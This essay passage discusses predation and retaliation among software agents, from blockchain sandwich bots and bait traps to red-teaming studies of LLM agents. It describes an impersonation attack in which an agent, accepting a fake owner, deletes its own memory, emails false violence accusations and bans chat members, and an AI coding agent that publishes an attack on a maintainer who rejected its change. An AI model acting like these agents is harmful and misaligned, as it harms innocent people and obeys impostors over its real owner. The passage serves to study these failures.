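Predation by software is routine on public blockchains. Orders to buy or sell often wait in public view before they take effect, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions can profit from choosing their sequence. In what traders call a sandwich attack, a bot that sees a large purchase coming buys first, lets the purchase push up the price, and sells right after. The buyer pays more, and the bot keeps the difference. Most of these bots are probably much simpler than language-model agents, but they pick their own victims, and usually neither side knows who the other is.

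In March 2021 the trader Nathan Worsley released two bait tokens, Salmonella and Listeria. Salmonella behaved normally for its owner but delivered only a tenth of the stated amount to anyone else. Worsley placed orders that looked easy to exploit, and the bots that bought ahead of him ended up with tokens they couldn't sell for what they had paid. CoinDesk (2021) reported that he made about $250,000 in a few hours, and that his main victim was Ethermine, a large mining pool that had announced days earlier that it was moving into this kind of trading.

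*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) identified 104 traps that tricked bots into handing over assets, with total losses of about $2.76 million. Only three had been public knowledge. In June 2026 Jaredfromsubway, one of the most notorious sandwich bots, lost about $7.5 million to a trap, according to *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot ‘Jaredfromsubway’ Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026).

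The people who set these traps made money from them, so the traps were not costly retaliation. They also had a reason to stay unknown, since they needed predators to keep coming, whereas a herder wants thieves to recognize him and keep away. With 101 of 104 traps unreported, hardly anyone could have earned a reputation from them.

Traps might still deter predators in general, because any order could be bait. Suppose a bot gains 10 from an ordinary order, loses 40 on bait, and can't tell them apart. It should stop attacking once more than one order in five is bait. Real traps can take far more relative to the gain from an attack. The 104 traps took an average of about $26,500 each, while the busiest bot that *No Place to Hide* (2026) found on the Tron blockchain grossed about $28 per attack. These figures come from different bots, but they suggest that one trap in roughly 950 orders could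 make blind attacks unprofitable.

Bots therefore stopped attacking blindly. Worsley's takings fell within days as the bots' owners learned to detect his tokens. Zellic, a security firm, explains that modern bots simulate an attack first and drop it if the simulation shows no profit. Trappers adapted in turn. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* describes a newer trap that uses ordinary tokens, passes the usual checks, and exploits a refund service instead.

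These precautions do not protect ordinary traders. The bot uses a simulation to check whether a particular order is profitable to attack, and a genuine order passes this check. The bot does not need information about who placed the order or what that person did to the last attacker.

Attacks continued after Salmonella. Less than a year later, Fortune (2022) reported that sandwich bots had flooded Ethereum. Some owners were moving to smaller blockchains, but the reason was competition from other bots. On Tron, *No Place to Hide* counted 38,567 sandwich attacks on orders that were supposed to be protected from them. Two bots carried out 77 percent of these attacks, and both were still active in June 2026. In late November, Toon (2026), in *Is Sky Frontier Foundation’s $25M payment plan another gift to MEV bots?*, expected such bots to target a planned debt repayment. There could have been even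 more attacks without the traps, but the clearest change is that bots choose their targets more carefully, and there is little sign that their owners gave up predation.

### When the bots' owners had the law on their side

Taking money from a predatory bot can also lead to prosecution. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran a validator, one of the computers that propose new blocks on Ethereum, and used a flaw in the software that delivers blocks to validators to carry out a bait-and-switch. US prosecutors charged them in May 2024 with offenses including wire fraud and money laundering. The trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree.

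A year later Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she found the government had not proved that the brothers made a material misrepresentation to the bots' owners, which wire fraud requires. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". But she ruled only on whether the trial evidence supported these charges, not on whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws.

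There is no sign that the brothers were avenging anything, and $25 million was a strong motive on its own. Their case matters for retaliation because a real avenger using similar methods would run the same legal risk. The brothers spent about two and a half years under indictment, and anyone planning to retaliate against a bot would have to include that risk in c, the cost of retaliating. The acquittal lowers c somewhat. According to the experts Fortune cites, sandwich attacks themselves were an allowed way to trade. For a while, then, the law threatened people who robbed the predators more than it threatened the predators, much like the courts in honor societies that punish the avenger along with the original offender.

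### Agents that trust a borrowed name

Unlike trading bots, which have narrow tasks, agents that read messages and manage their owners' accounts can be attacked by simply telling them what to do. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, with their own email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

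One researcher changed her Discord display name to that of Chris, who owned an agent called Ash. Ash refused to obey her in a channel where they had already interacted, because it noticed that her user ID was not Chris's. She then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted her as its owner. It followed her orders to delete the files that held its memory, its instructions and its notes on the people it had met. She also renamed it and reassigned control over it.

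An attack like this disables the victim before it can respond, so it raises the probability s defined earlier. The person now in control decides whether the agent retaliates, and could turn a feared agent against its former owner.

Attackers can also direct an agent's hostility at innocent people. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added a list of banned members with alleged offenses such as violence. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server.

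Attackers could exploit an agent built to punish wrongdoers in the same way, with more damaging results. Others might see its record of swift retaliation without knowing that it had repeatedly punished the wrong targets.

The agents resisted some attacks. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. An agent refused to pass on a fake system announcement with hidden instructions, and one of the Claude agents warned the other that a researcher was manipulating it. *Agents of Chaos* is a study of single cases, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. On Discord, giving the agent its owner's permanent user number would be a fairly simple fix for the flaw that allowed the impersonation. Shapira and colleagues point out that this is much harder when an agent works across several services with no shared identifier. A digital signature from the owner would work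 across all of them if the agent always required one.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI coding agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

This was retaliation in the everyday sense, but Shambaugh had taken nothing from the agent. Maintainers are supposed to reject contributions that don't meet a project's rules. The agent also gave up very little by publishing the post, and there is no clear sign that it meant to influence how people would treat it later. More likely it produced the kind of angry post that people write in such situations, since its training text must contain many of them.

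The post could still have deterred others, because a volunteer who has read about it may hesitate before rejecting another agent's work. That would be intimidation, and it would protect bad contributions as well as good ones. Fear of retaliation discourages whatever the agent punishes, so a developer who wants to deter theft has to make sure the agent can tell theft from an ordinary refusal.

### The enforcers in the background

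All of these systems have some outside authority. Discord can suspend an account, and a site that hosts code can ban an agent that harasses maintainers. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* controlled the machines their agents ran on. Public blockchains come closest to having no outside enforcer, but even there prosecutors pursued two people for years over what they did to a few bots. Predators and retaliators may both have held back for fear of such authorities, so it is hard to say how they would behave if there were none.

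Attacks that never happen are even harder to study. If a platform's logs show fewer thefts from one agent than from another, thieves may fear the first agent, or it may have better security or less worth stealing. Public blockchains offer a rare chance to separate these explanations, because researchers can sometimes reconstruct which orders a bot could have attacked at a profit and compare them with the ones it did attack. A test would require a trader to keep one address, openly set traps for every bot that attacked it, and continue placing ordinary orders. If bots then spared those ordinary orders more often than equally profitable orders from other people, reputation would be the likely reason. The trader would probably lose money on the traps, since bots that knew the address would avoid them.
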